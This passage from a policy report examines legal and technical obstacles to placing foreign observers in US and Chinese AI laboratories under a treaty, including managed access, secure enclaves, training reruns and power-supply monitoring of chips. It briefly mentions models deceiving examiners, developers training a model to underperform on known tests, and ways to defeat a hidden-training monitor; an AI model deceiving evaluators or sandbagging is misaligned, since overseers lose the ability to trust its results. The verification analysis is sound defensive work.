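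On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. Four days later Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Officials arranged an exemption for a whole workforce in two weeks, which suggests that when an administration wants people to have access, export law is a much smaller obstacle than it appears. The episode also means that a Chinese observer with all the required permissions could lose access overnight, through a letter the public might never see.

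### An American engineer in a Chinese laboratory

The American engineer would first have trouble finding the institute, because China's counterpart to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is a network of existing institutions. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represents China abroad and did not appear to be set up to test models itself. Its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its leaders credibly claim government support, but the exact relationship was unclear when the study appeared in June 2025.

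Several members of the network do test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy for the telecommunications industry. An agreement with CnAISDA would not give the engineer a right to enter any of them, so a laboratory could refuse her entry even if the association welcomed her. A treaty would have to name the laboratory and the government body that can give it orders.

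China's AI regulations would not help a foreign observer get into a laboratory. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind services offered to the public, but that the rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role in a laboratory. In published guidance, a national standards committee mentions models deceiving their evaluators and asks developers to check safety during training. The guidance is not binding and creates no right of access.

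Four broader laws would affect her daily work:

- The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised with effect from May 2024, covers secret matters in science and technology as well as defence. It allows for foreigners who need to know state secrets for their work, under separate state rules. It also protects "work secrets", information below the level of a state secret whose release could still do harm.
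- The Counter-Espionage Law, revised with effect from July 2023, covers documents and data related to "national security or interests" as well as state secrets. The state security authorities may also inspect a suspect's electronic devices.
- The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, requires special handling of "important data", which need a government security assessment before they leave the country. Her reports to Washington could easily contain some.
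- The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation provides controlled items to a foreigner. Like the American deemed-export rule, it can therefore apply to a conversation inside the country.

None of these laws makes the posting impossible, because each has an approval procedure or applies only to unauthorised conduct. Their vagueness is the larger problem. An American company can look up whether a technology is on the control list, and sue if Commerce invents a new category. In China, an official could decide months later that a training log had been an intelligence matter, and a court would be unlikely to disagree. The engineer would want a written list of the records she may see, approved in advance by the state secrets and state security authorities. The Chinese researchers would need that list even more, since they could face long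 prison terms for giving her the wrong file.

China's system has one advantage, which is that the same leadership stands above every authority whose approval the engineer needs. If that leadership wanted her there, the papers could be ready quickly, though it could also withdraw them quickly. In the United States, Commerce, State, Energy, the White House and Congress would each have to remove some obstacle, and any one of them could hold up the exchange.

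### The same posting in Britain

Britain has no general deemed-export rule. Its Export Control Order 2008 mainly covers technology that leaves the country, and applies to transfers inside Britain chiefly when the provider knows the technology will be used for weapons of mass destruction abroad. A foreign observer at the AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, could therefore read much of the training code without an export licence.

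Secrecy law would affect a foreign observer more than export control would. The National Security Act 2023, most of which took effect that December, makes it an offence to obtain protected information or trade secrets for a foreign power without authority. British officials could also commit an offence under the Official Secrets Act 1989 by showing the observer certain documents without permission. Citizens of many countries, including China, need a Foreign Office certificate before they apply for a visa for a research post in a sensitive subject. Ministers could authorise most of this access themselves, but they would need Parliament to give foreign observers immunity or a right to enter private premises.

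### Refusals that blame the law

The table sorts the obstacles by who could remove them.

| Obstacle | Source of the rule | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to NIST | Agency policy, under review in March 2026 | A decision by NIST or Commerce |
| Controlled civilian technology | Export Administration Regulations | A licence, or a new exception written by Commerce |
| Weapons data | Arms regulations, and sanctions on China from 1990 | State Department approval and a presidential waiver |
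| Classified information other than nuclear weapons data | Executive Order 12968 (1995) | A new presidential order |
| Nuclear weapons data | Atomic Energy Act (1954) | A formal agreement to verify a treaty, or a new law |
| Companies' secrets held by CAISI | Trade Secrets Act (1948) | The companies' consent, or a new law |
| Entry to nuclear weapons laboratories | Defence act for 2025 | A waiver, or a new law |
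| Chinese secrets and data | Laws of 2020 to 2024 | Approval from the authorities concerned, or a ratified treaty |

A government that doesn't want a foreign observer has a reason to say that its law forbids the visit. The other side can ask which provision applies, which official could waive it, and whether anyone has applied for a waiver. If the State Department refuses to let a Chinese engineer watch a test on nerve agents, a president could change that policy. If CAISI refuses to show him a company's confidential code, its staff may be right that they would go to prison for doing so. Governments can negotiate over the first refusal, but the second would require a legislature to change the law.

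Licences can start an exchange but are a poor basis for a permanent one, because Commerce can add conditions to a licence or revoke it, and a new administration can restore an old policy. Wilful violations of the Export Control Reform Act also carry up to 20 years in prison, so a cautious laboratory lawyer would tell staff to show the observer as little as possible whenever a licence was unclear. A law that ordered Commerce to issue the licences and protected staff who complied in good faith would largely remove the fear of prosecution.

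Before the agreement took effect, each party could also list every domestic rule that might block an observer and certify that it had changed or waived each one. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its internal law to justify breaking a treaty. China is a party to that convention. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. The principle would help in a diplomatic dispute, but it would not protect an individual American researcher from legal action in an American court.

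### How earlier treaties got inspectors through the door

The US Supreme Court confirmed in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties bind the country under international law but have no force in its courts until Congress passes a law to implement them. In China, a 1990 law requires the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress to ratify any treaty that departs from existing law. Neither government could therefore count on a signature at a summit to override its secrecy laws.

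The Chemical Weapons Convention is the fullest example of how to admit foreign inspectors. Its verification annex requires a state to give inspectors visas valid for at least two years, within 30 days of acknowledging receipt of the list of names. The state can reject anyone on the list within the same 30 days. It can also object to an inspector it has already accepted, but it must give a reason, and the objection takes effect only 30 days later. Once the state has notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from the team.

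A resident AI observer is always in the middle of an inspection, so under the last provision the host could never remove her. The 30-day delay would work better, because she could keep working for a month after an objection, long enough to finish her current checks and introduce a successor. If the host suspected her of spying, the treaty could let it bar her at once, but the exemption would be suspended until a successor arrived.

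The convention also gives inspectors most diplomatic immunities. The host cannot arrest them, search their papers or enter their living quarters. Only the director-general of the inspecting organisation can waive an inspector's immunity. If the United States and China sent their own nationals as observers, as the MIRI draft proposes, the power to waive immunity would presumably belong to the sending government, which would be reluctant to admit that its engineer was a spy.

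Immunity protects the visitor but not the host's employees, who remain subject to their own country's laws, so Congress had to deal with them separately. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 authorises officials to pass companies' confidential information to the inspectors and creates a search warrant procedure for when a company refuses entry. The Commerce Department's export regulations exempt material that the inspecting organisation needs for its official work. An AI treaty could use the Act's provisions and the export exception almost unchanged. Warrants would matter if the declared laboratory belonged to a private company, because a treaty cannot override the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. The company could also consent to inspections as a condition of receiving permission for exempt research.

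The same act also weakens the convention it implements. It lets the president refuse any inspection that he believes may threaten national security, an exemption the convention does not contain. If Congress added a similar exemption to the law implementing an AI treaty, China's legislature would surely do the same, and each government could then close its laboratory to observers whenever their presence became inconvenient.

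In the nuclear case, the agreement itself contains the exception. The United States accepted an Additional Protocol with the IAEA, although as a recognised nuclear power it didn't have to. The protocol's first article excludes IAEA access to activities with "direct national security significance" and to associated places and information, and the United States decides what qualifies. Protocols for countries without nuclear weapons have no such exclusion. China's protocol, in force since 2002, mainly covers its nuclear dealings with those countries.

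The national security exclusion did little harm to the American protocol because everyone already knew that the United States had nuclear weapons, and the inspections were largely a gesture to reassure countries that had given them up. Inspections under an AI treaty, however, would have to catch cheating by the two strongest powers. A laboratory that trains models to break into computer systems plainly has direct national security significance, so copying the American clause would exclude nearly all the exempt research worth observing.

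The parties could let governments exclude foreign observers everywhere except at declared laboratories. A government could still keep an experiment secret by running it outside the exemption, where the ordinary limits on training would apply. This would not satisfy a defence ministry that wanted both secrecy and a training run above those limits, and the negotiators would have to refuse it one of the two.

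Legislation would also take time. The United States signed its Additional Protocol in June 1998, the Senate approved it in 2004, Congress passed the implementing law in 2006, and the protocol took effect in January 2009. An AI agreement would need observers sooner than that. Scher and colleagues propose introducing their agreement in stages. During the early stages, legislatures could pass the necessary laws while the two governments exchanged observers for tests they could already open by licence, such as those on published models with no connection to weapons.

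## What a host state gives away and how access can be limited

Even if legislatures removed the legal bars to foreign observers, governments would still worry about what the observers could learn. The host could recover from some leaks but not from others.

| What leaks | What a rival could do with it | Whether the host can undo the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model or train it further, starting the same day | No, though the copy loses value as better models appear |
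| Training methods | Improve its own models | No, and a good method can stay useful for years |
| Weapons-related test material | Learn which answers about a pathogen or a bomb are correct | Only in part, because new test questions do not make the old answers secret again |
| Security weaknesses | Break in later | Mostly, by repairing them and changing the keys |
| Companies' secrets | Pass them to a competitor | No, though a court may punish whoever leaked them |
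| How far ahead or behind the host is | Decide whether to speed up or bargain harder | No, but the information is soon out of date |

An observer is more likely to leak methods than weights, though governments may worry most about weights. Weights are large files, so the host has a chance of noticing when someone copies them, but it may never find out that an observer described a training method to colleagues at home.

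How much the host loses by admitting an observer also depends on what its rival can already steal. RAND sorts AI security into five levels, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* reported in September 2024 that no company had reached level three, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. If a foreign intelligence service can still steal the weights from outside, keeping an observer out protects less. But an observer could still add to the loss by explaining which of the stolen files matter.

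### Which safety research rivals could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines three risks to a state that does safety research with a rival. The work could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give the partner an opportunity to do harm. The paper divides the first risk in two, because a state may object to research that makes everyone's models more powerful, or only to research that helps its rival catch up.

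The first risk includes capability externalities, in which safety research makes a model more capable in general. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers use it to discourage harmful answers, but it also makes models better at following instructions.

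The sensitive information may have nothing to do with AI. For example, researchers need to know a lot about a country's computer networks to estimate how much damage a model could do to them. Joint work also creates opportunities for harm, such as hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides will use.

Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of research against these risks:

| Area | Advances everyone's capabilities | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes sensitive information | Gives opportunities for harm |
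|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are the safest because they mostly contain what both sides already know. Verification methods, such as ways to prove how much computing power a training run used, check claims about a model without improving it. Developing them might still require a state to describe its chips, and a partner could plant a backdoor that lets it fake compliance. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce that danger. Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster, is riskier because people can use it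 for almost anything.

Evaluating models for hacking or weapons skills takes specialist knowledge that a rival might lack. The techniques that bring out a model's best performance in a test can also improve it as a product. For example, telling models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have the instruction built in. A good test also lets anyone who wants to build a dangerous model measure their progress.

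Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals work together on less sensitive evaluations, such as tests for false or biased answers. But a treaty would need foreign observers mainly for tests of hacking and weapons skills, which are among the riskiest to share. Misalignment research, which the ratings do not cover separately, involves fewer weapons secrets but could still reveal general training methods.

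The risk ratings are preliminary, and none is higher than moderate. They also concern partners, and an observer could learn less than a partner, perhaps confirming that a test took place and stayed within its computing limit without seeing every question. All 22 researchers behind the ratings work at Western institutions, and Chinese experts might assess the risks differently. Still, the low rating for verification research suggests that the United States and China could start by developing the tools that would later limit what their observers see.

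### Spying through the weapons inspections in Iraq

A host that suspects observers of spying can point to Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched the country for forbidden weapons and eventually monitored more than 300 sites, many with video cameras. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio instead, through a chain of relay stations.

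According to Gellman (1999), the American technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the stations to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These messages had little to do with UNSCOM's work. American officials told neither Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, nor his successor, Richard Butler. The officials had considered the possibility that discovery might discredit arms inspections, but they thought discovery was unlikely and the information was worth the risk.

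Gellman relied on documents and anonymous officials. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians regularly took the stations apart and should have found the antennas. Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the White House and the State Department would not comment directly on the allegation. They had already confirmed a separate operation, known to UNSCOM's leaders, that listened to the Iraqi security services.

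Gellman's article appeared in March 1999, three months after the inspectors left Iraq ahead of American and British air strikes, so it did not cause the breakdown. But Iraq had used earlier allegations of spying as an excuse to expel the American inspectors and later all the others, according to the Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*. The UN closed UNSCOM in 1999 because Iraq refused to deal with it any longer.

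The successor body, UNMOVIC, employed its inspectors as UN civil servants instead of borrowing them from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, promised that inspectors would receive intelligence from governments but give none back. In 111 days in Iraq, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, and Iraq did not refuse entry to any of them. Iraq probably allowed this access more because American troops were gathering nearby than because of the new staffing rules.

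The MIRI draft takes nearly the opposite approach, because its technical body would give the United States and China everything it collected. The two countries would also openly provide the auditors, so the host would know whom they worked for. But an auditor's laptop or analysis software could still secretly do what the relay stations did.

### Drug companies and the biological weapons protocol

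Companies can oppose inspections even when they have nothing illegal to hide. In the 1990s, governments began negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), whose members developed more than 90% of the world's new medicines, supported the general aim. *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests in the Negotiation of a BWC Compliance Protocol* (Woollett, 1998) lists PhRMA's main worries as the loss of business secrets, unfair damage to companies' reputations, and expensive new rules.

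The industry would accept surprise inspections based on strong evidence, but not routine visits or visits to clarify a company's declaration. A knowledgeable visitor might learn something valuable to a competitor, and the press might treat an ordinary visit as an accusation. Industry representatives also told Seachrist, a reporter for BioWorld Today, that visits announced well in advance would catch nobody, because a guilty plant could flush its equipment with bleach beforehand.

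In August 2000 Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues published *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, a joint paper by members of PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists. The scientists considered the routine and clarification visits essential, while the industry thought they were not worth the risk. Both groups wanted each plant's managers, not the government, to decide what visitors could see. This would protect secrets well, but it would let a cheating company decide where the inspectors went.

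The United States rejected the protocol on 25 July 2001, after about seven years of talks. Mahley, the American negotiator, argued in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that it would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" without making compliance easier to check. The Arms Control Association reported that he also saw "almost no chance" that inspectors would find anything useful in countries that were cheating.

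Supporters of the visits replied that the prospect of inspection would make cheating harder. According to another Arms Control Association article, Douglas MacEachin, the CIA's former deputy director for intelligence, thought the best place for a government to hide a weapons programme was a commercial plant, where it could buy equipment without raising suspicion. If inspectors might visit the plant, the government would have to build a secret site, which would be harder and riskier. An AI observer could similarly make a declared laboratory less useful for cheating, even if she never caught anyone.

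The rejection was due partly to the industry's objections and partly to the government's wish to protect its own secrets. Inside Defense reported that a group of industry experts later proposed trial inspections at American plants. But the convention still had no formal verification system in 2026, and CBW Events' *WG9* (2026) describes a "stuttering start" to a new round of talks that August.

AI companies would have stronger grounds for concern than drug makers. A drug maker can often show that a production line makes vaccine without handing over the bacterial strain that makes the vaccine profitable. An AI company's training code is both one of its most valuable secrets and some of the best evidence of what it is doing.

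### Managed access in the UK-Norway trials

*Managed access* means letting outsiders into a sensitive site under agreed limits that protect its secrets. Klotz and colleagues explain that the Chemical Weapons Convention's version, which the American chemical industry helped to write, also binds the host. The host may cover a machine or lock a door, but must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way.

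Britain and Norway tested managed access on one of the hardest cases, the dismantling of a nuclear warhead. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes how they swapped roles so that Britain would not reveal its own weapons secrets. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power that had promised to dismantle its last ten bombs, and British experts played inspectors from "Luvania", which had none. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The procedure had six main steps:

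1. Torland declared what it would dismantle, and in December 2008 the inspectors visited the site to agree on what they could see and do.
2. Before the main visit in June 2009, Torland checked the inspectors' backgrounds. It also gave them an office outside the secure area, where they could use their own computers.
3. At the entrance to the secure area, they handed over phones and watches and went through a metal detector. For the purposes of the exercise, they also changed into clothes that Torland provided.
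4. Inside, guards escorted them, covers hid sensitive objects, and markings on the floor showed where they could not go. Torland's staff took the measurements with Torland's equipment while the inspectors watched.
5. The inspectors wrote in numbered notepads, which Torland collected and read before they left. Torland also had to release any measurements before the inspectors could take them to their office.
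6. The inspectors wrote a report, and Torland added its comments.

The inspectors needed to know whether a closed container held the radioactive part of the bomb, but a full radiation reading could have revealed its design. The two countries built an *information barrier*, a detector that compared the reading with the declared material, showed a green or red light, and deleted the data. They designed it together because otherwise neither side would have had reason to trust the light. To detect tampering, the inspectors put glitter glue on the seals and photographed the random pattern, which the host could not easily copy.

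The inspectors concluded with high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the whole process. But they could not establish that the object at the start was a real Odin bomb, the type Torland had declared, because a green light showed only that the container held the right kind of material. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the *initialization problem*, and they did not solve it.

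They also found weaknesses on both sides. The covers that protected secrets could also have hidden a container for stolen material. At times the inspectors outnumbered Torland's staff, so some could take measurements unsupervised. Torland also had to consider whether several harmless answers might together reveal a secret. Both sides still had many details to negotiate after they thought they had settled nearly everything.

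The exercise involved two friendly countries and a fake bomb, and the inspectors called their host's cooperation "exemplary". FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that a similar exercise by the United States and Britain in 2010 and 2011 showed how easily the two sides can lose confidence in the process. Rival states would probably lose confidence sooner than friendly ones.

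### Managed access in an AI laboratory

The American engineer in the Chinese laboratory could work under similar limits. She would have an office outside the secure area, use the host's computers inside it, and leave her notes for review. Limits on what she could read and hear would matter more than limits on where she could go, because most of the evidence in an AI laboratory is information.

| Limit | What it protects | What she could not verify |
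|---|---|---|
| Covered screens | Security settings, weapons-related answers, unrelated projects | Whether a covered project is really unrelated |
| Escorted interviews | Secrets that an employee might let slip | Whether the employee would say the same in private |
| Summary logs | Training methods and settings | Whether the training tasks matched the approved plan |
| Answers from a trusted intermediary | The full code and results | Whether the answers are right, and anything she did not think to ask |

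Covering screens would do little harm if it hid only alarm systems and passwords, which reveal almost nothing about compliance. Covering a model's answers in a weapons test would do more harm, because someone checking compliance could see that the model scored 60% but not whether the questions were about nerve agents or ordinary chemistry.

Escorts would make interviews much less useful. Iraq obstructed UNMOVIC's attempts to interview scientists without government minders. According to an Arms Control Association article, interviews abroad probably would not have worked either, because the scientists would still have been afraid. An AI laboratory could let an escort watch through a window without hearing the conversation. That would stop employees from handing over documents, but they could still tell the inspector secrets.

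A site with 300 H100s performs about 7 × 10²² useful operations a week, so a summary log that gave only the weekly total could hide seven runs of 10²² FLOP, the size at which the MIRI draft begins to require approval. A log that listed every job would show the size of each run, but a reader would still need to see the training tasks to know what the run had taught the model.

A trusted intermediary, perhaps an engineer from a neutral country, could read everything and answer agreed questions. The American engineer might ask whether the laboratory had used any training tasks outside the registered plan, and the intermediary would answer yes, no or unclear. But the intermediary would learn all the secrets, and both governments would have to trust his skill as well as his honesty.

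Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish between 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possibilities, so a clever questioner might reconstruct a training recipe one setting at a time. The host would want to limit the number of questions and see them all before agreeing to any, but this would make it harder for the questioner to follow up on a suspicious answer.

A program could replace the intermediary for simple checks. It could compare the full log with the approved plan and show a green or red light, like the information barrier in Norway. The two countries would have to develop it together, and it would catch only the violations they had foreseen. The section on remote access covers more elaborate technical barriers.

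The laboratory could also give her a *hash* of each set of weights, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. Like a glitter seal, the hash would let her check later that the weights were the same, without giving her a copy. But the initialization problem would arise again, because she could not tell from a hash how the laboratory trained the model or whether it was the model the state had declared.

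The best compromise would be to hide security systems and weapons-related answers and withhold the weights, but let the foreign staff member read the training tasks and code changes, where diverted research is most likely to show up. The host would risk revealing its methods, but could reduce this risk by using only published methods in exempt experiments. She would then learn little from the code, and an unfamiliar method would stand out. However, tests like OpenAI's on gpt-oss, which relied on the company's own training methods, would be weaker.

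### A rival's say in what a state may study

A state could protect every secret and still lose some sovereignty by giving a foreign government a say in its research. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would have such a say through their vetoes.

Suppose American researchers want to train a model to attack a copy of the software that runs the country's power grid, so that engineers can fix the weaknesses before attackers exploit them. To explain why the project needs an exemption, the researchers might have to describe those weaknesses to China. If they kept the description vague, China could reasonably suspect that they were building a weapon. Some researchers would avoid such topics even though no one had formally forbidden them, and the country would lose useful defensive work.

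Even a defeated country has some control over inspections on its territory. The UN panel that reviewed the Iraqi inspections in 1999 wanted them to be intrusive, but also to respect Iraq's "sovereignty, dignity and sensitivities". The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation into the Iraq war, quotes the panel's conclusion that no inspection system could work on the ground without Iraq's acceptance. The United States and China could each refuse inspections far more easily than Iraq could.

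The parties could reduce the host state's loss of control by separating observation from approval. They would agree in advance on rules for exempt research, such as a computing limit and a list of permitted subjects. Each state would then choose its own projects within those rules, and foreign observers could report a breach but not reject a project. The rules would have to be fairly precise, and a useful project that nobody had foreseen would still require negotiation.

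### Letting a rival see enough

Secrecy also carries risks for the host. If the United States cannot see what a Chinese laboratory is doing, it may assume the worst and speed up its own work. A state with a modest safety project could therefore benefit from letting its rival see that the project is modest.

Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The aircraft could carry only approved sensors with an agreed resolution. The observed country could inspect the plane before the flight or provide one of its own. Each side learned enough about the other's forces to reduce the risk of a dangerous misunderstanding but could not photograph every detail.

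States have also deliberately shared useful information with rivals. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Both countries were safer if neither had an accidental explosion, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. An AI laboratory might similarly share a method of keeping models from copying themselves to other computers, if the method did not also reveal how to train better models.

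This argument is convincing when the facts are reassuring, but a visit might alarm a rival that found the laboratory far more advanced than it had expected. The rival would also keep what it had learned if the agreement ended. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021, but both could keep the photographs they had already taken. The parties to an AI agreement could therefore begin by showing each other facts that soon go out of date, such as chip counts and test scores, and open their training code only after those exchanges had gone well.

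## Remote access in place of resident observers

Secure remote access could give an observer some of the information she would get inside a laboratory. The American engineer could check the Chinese laboratory from Washington. China would not have to let a possible spy into the building, and she would not need a visa or immunity. The United States could also use a different specialist for each test, instead of relying on whichever engineer had agreed to live abroad.

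### One remote check from start to finish

Suppose the laboratory has registered a plan to train a model on hacking tasks, and the engineer suspects that it has also been training the model on mathematics. She has 500 mathematics problems that nobody outside her office has seen. China will not send her the weights. She will not send China the problems, because, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns, a developer who knows the test can train a model to do badly on it. They could run the test anyway, in five steps:

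1. The laboratory commits itself to a record. After each stage of training, it calculates hashes of the weights, the code and the training tasks, and sends them to the treaty's technical body. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct a file from its hash, but if the laboratory later substitutes a weaker model, the hashes will not match.
2. The two sides agree on a short program that both can read. It will give the problems to the model, mark the answers and release one number, the percentage correct.
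3. The laboratory starts the program in a *secure enclave*, a sealed environment in which the processor encrypts everything in memory. The keys stay inside the chip, so even the computer's owner should see only scrambled data.
4. The engineer asks for *attestation*, which is signed evidence of what software the enclave is running. The chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the result with a secret key that only this chip holds. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let her check the signature. Her request includes a random number, so the laboratory cannot reply with an old report. If the hash matches the agreed program, she sends the problems in a form that only this enclave can decrypt.
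5. The laboratory loads the weights. The program checks their hash against the registered one, runs the test and releases the score. When the enclave shuts down, it destroys its memory keys.

If the model solves 70% of the problems and the version from before the hacking project solved 40%, the engineer has good reason to ask for the training tasks. The laboratory has disclosed very little, because a score in whole percentages has only 101 possible values, which is less than seven bits of information. A million scores would fit into a megabyte, while the weights of a large model take up many gigabytes. The laboratory would still want to limit the number of tests, just as it would limit questions to a trusted intermediary.

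The initialization problem remains, because the laboratory could be using a different model from the one it registered. Scher and Thiergart suggest also running the model in an enclave during training or everyday use, so that an examiner can compare the hashes. This helps only if the laboratory does all its work in enclaves.

### Who would have to be honest

According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the company that runs the computer and the company that made the chip would have to work together to break an enclave's guarantees. A business that rents a computer from a cloud provider can reasonably assume that they won't. The American engineer can't assume this about a Chinese data centre with Huawei chips, because the Chinese government could order both companies to cooperate. A Chinese examiner would have the same problem with Nvidia chips in an American data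 centre.

If the Chinese laboratory used Nvidia chips, the operator and the manufacturer would be under different governments. That would reassure the engineer, but China might suspect that the United States could read the weights through a backdoor in the chips.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that users also have to trust whoever guards the computer, because chip designers have accepted weaker protection against physical attack in return for speed. Researchers disclosed practical physical attacks in 2025. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that well-guarded sites resist them better because the attacker needs physical access. But in a declared laboratory, the guards work for the state that might want to cheat.

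The two countries could instead put the enclave in a small computing centre that they guard together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls this a trusted cluster. The examining side would supply and secure the computers. The host would guard the outer room, control every connection to the outside, and search people as they left. This is much more convincing than an enclave in the host's own machine hall, but it requires staff from both countries on site.

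### Trials of sealed tests

The fullest trial so far involved organisations that trusted each other reasonably well. In a paper from November 2026, Trask and colleagues describe testing Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, on secret prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. The prompts, which no model had ever processed, covered subjects such as chemical and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks and self-harm. The test ran in an enclave with one H100 on Google's cloud. Staff of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and judged them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts on harmful content.

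A 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the British institute had used GPT-2 (a long-obsolete public model) and five rows of a biology dataset. As far as Trask and colleagues know, the new trial was the first in which both the model and the test were actually secret.

Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, citing a 2023 Nvidia article. Staff time was a larger burden, because the partners had to negotiate legal agreements and review each other's code. Two rival governments would need far longer to do both.

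The trial also had gaps that would be unacceptable in a treaty. The full design lets either side hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. Google would have had to rewrite too much of its software to meet this condition, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google also owned the model and ran the computer, and its own services signed and verified the computer's attestation report. The trial is good evidence that the method works between willing partners, but it did not test whether a dishonest host could defeat it.

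Larger models need many chips working together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's current systems also encrypt the links between chips in one machine. Trask and colleagues still list secure tests across many machines as future work.

### Questions, internals, reruns and monitoring

Questioning a model is the simplest kind of remote access. An examiner could also study the model's internal workings, repeat part of its training, or continuously monitor the chips.

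| Kind of access | What the examiner can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model | How well the registered model does on her tests | How it was trained, and what more training would add |
| Inspection of its internals | Signs of knowledge or aims that its answers do not reveal | Whether her methods would find every hidden aim |
| Rerun of part of the training | Whether the declared code and tasks produce the declared weights | What else the laboratory did, and why |
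| Continuous monitoring | Whether the chips are doing something other than declared work | The purpose of the work, and any chips without sensors |

Inspecting a model's internals matters most for misalignment research, because a model built to deceive its users may also deceive an examiner who only asks it questions. But a program that can read the weights could also leak them, a few numbers at a time. The host could block the program from reading individual weights and limit how much data it releases. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also raises the possibility of an AI auditor that would work inside the sealed environment, follow up on what it found, and then have its memory erased. It could ask better questions than a fixed program and, unlike a human auditor, would not leave with secrets. However, nobody yet knows when such auditors will be reliable enough, and both governments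 would have to trust the same one.

To allow reruns, the laboratory saves the model's weights at regular intervals during training. The examiner picks some intervals at random, starts each from its saved weights, repeats the declared training and checks whether the result matches the next saved weights. If the laboratory secretly used mathematics tasks in ten of 1,000 intervals, an examiner who reruns 50 has about a 40% chance of picking at least one of the ten. Those 50 reruns would take 100 H100s about two weeks for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

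A rerun is unlikely to match the record exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The examiner has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest laboratory can try to hide cheating within them. Even a successful rerun confirms only that the record is accurate. If the laboratory had declared the mathematics tasks, the rerun would match, and someone would still have to read the tasks to notice that they did not belong in a hacking project.

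In theory, the laboratory could instead provide a *zero-knowledge proof*, a mathematical proof that it did the declared training, without revealing anything else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the view that such proofs would take too much computing power at this scale, and that reruns on a neutral cluster are more practical.

### Watching the power supply

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested continuous monitoring from outside the chip. A probe clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the patterns of permitted work, which included answering prompts and sitting idle, from these recordings and raised an alarm at anything different. One day's recordings contained 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary answers. The monitor detected all of them, with a median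 delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

This is better than earlier methods, which learned to recognise training from labelled examples. Those methods were right 97 or 98% of the time in ordinary conditions, but Kimpson reports that in one study the detection rate fell to 43% when training was disguised in a way the examples did not include.

Kimpson's monitor also has a serious weakness, because its alarm level depends on recordings that must contain only permitted work. Adding about 90 seconds of training to some 28 minutes of these recordings made one form of hidden training undetectable. The monitor raised no alarm during permitted work, so nothing seemed wrong. Someone would therefore have to supervise the recording, probably in person, before anyone could rely on the monitor from abroad. The experiment also used only one chip and a very small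 model, and the operator did not adapt its disguises to the monitor.

A monitor could also record the data that passes between machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes doing this with a gateway device that both sides could trust. The device exists only as a schematic design, and the paper does not cover how to judge whether the declared work is allowed.

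### Which methods are ready

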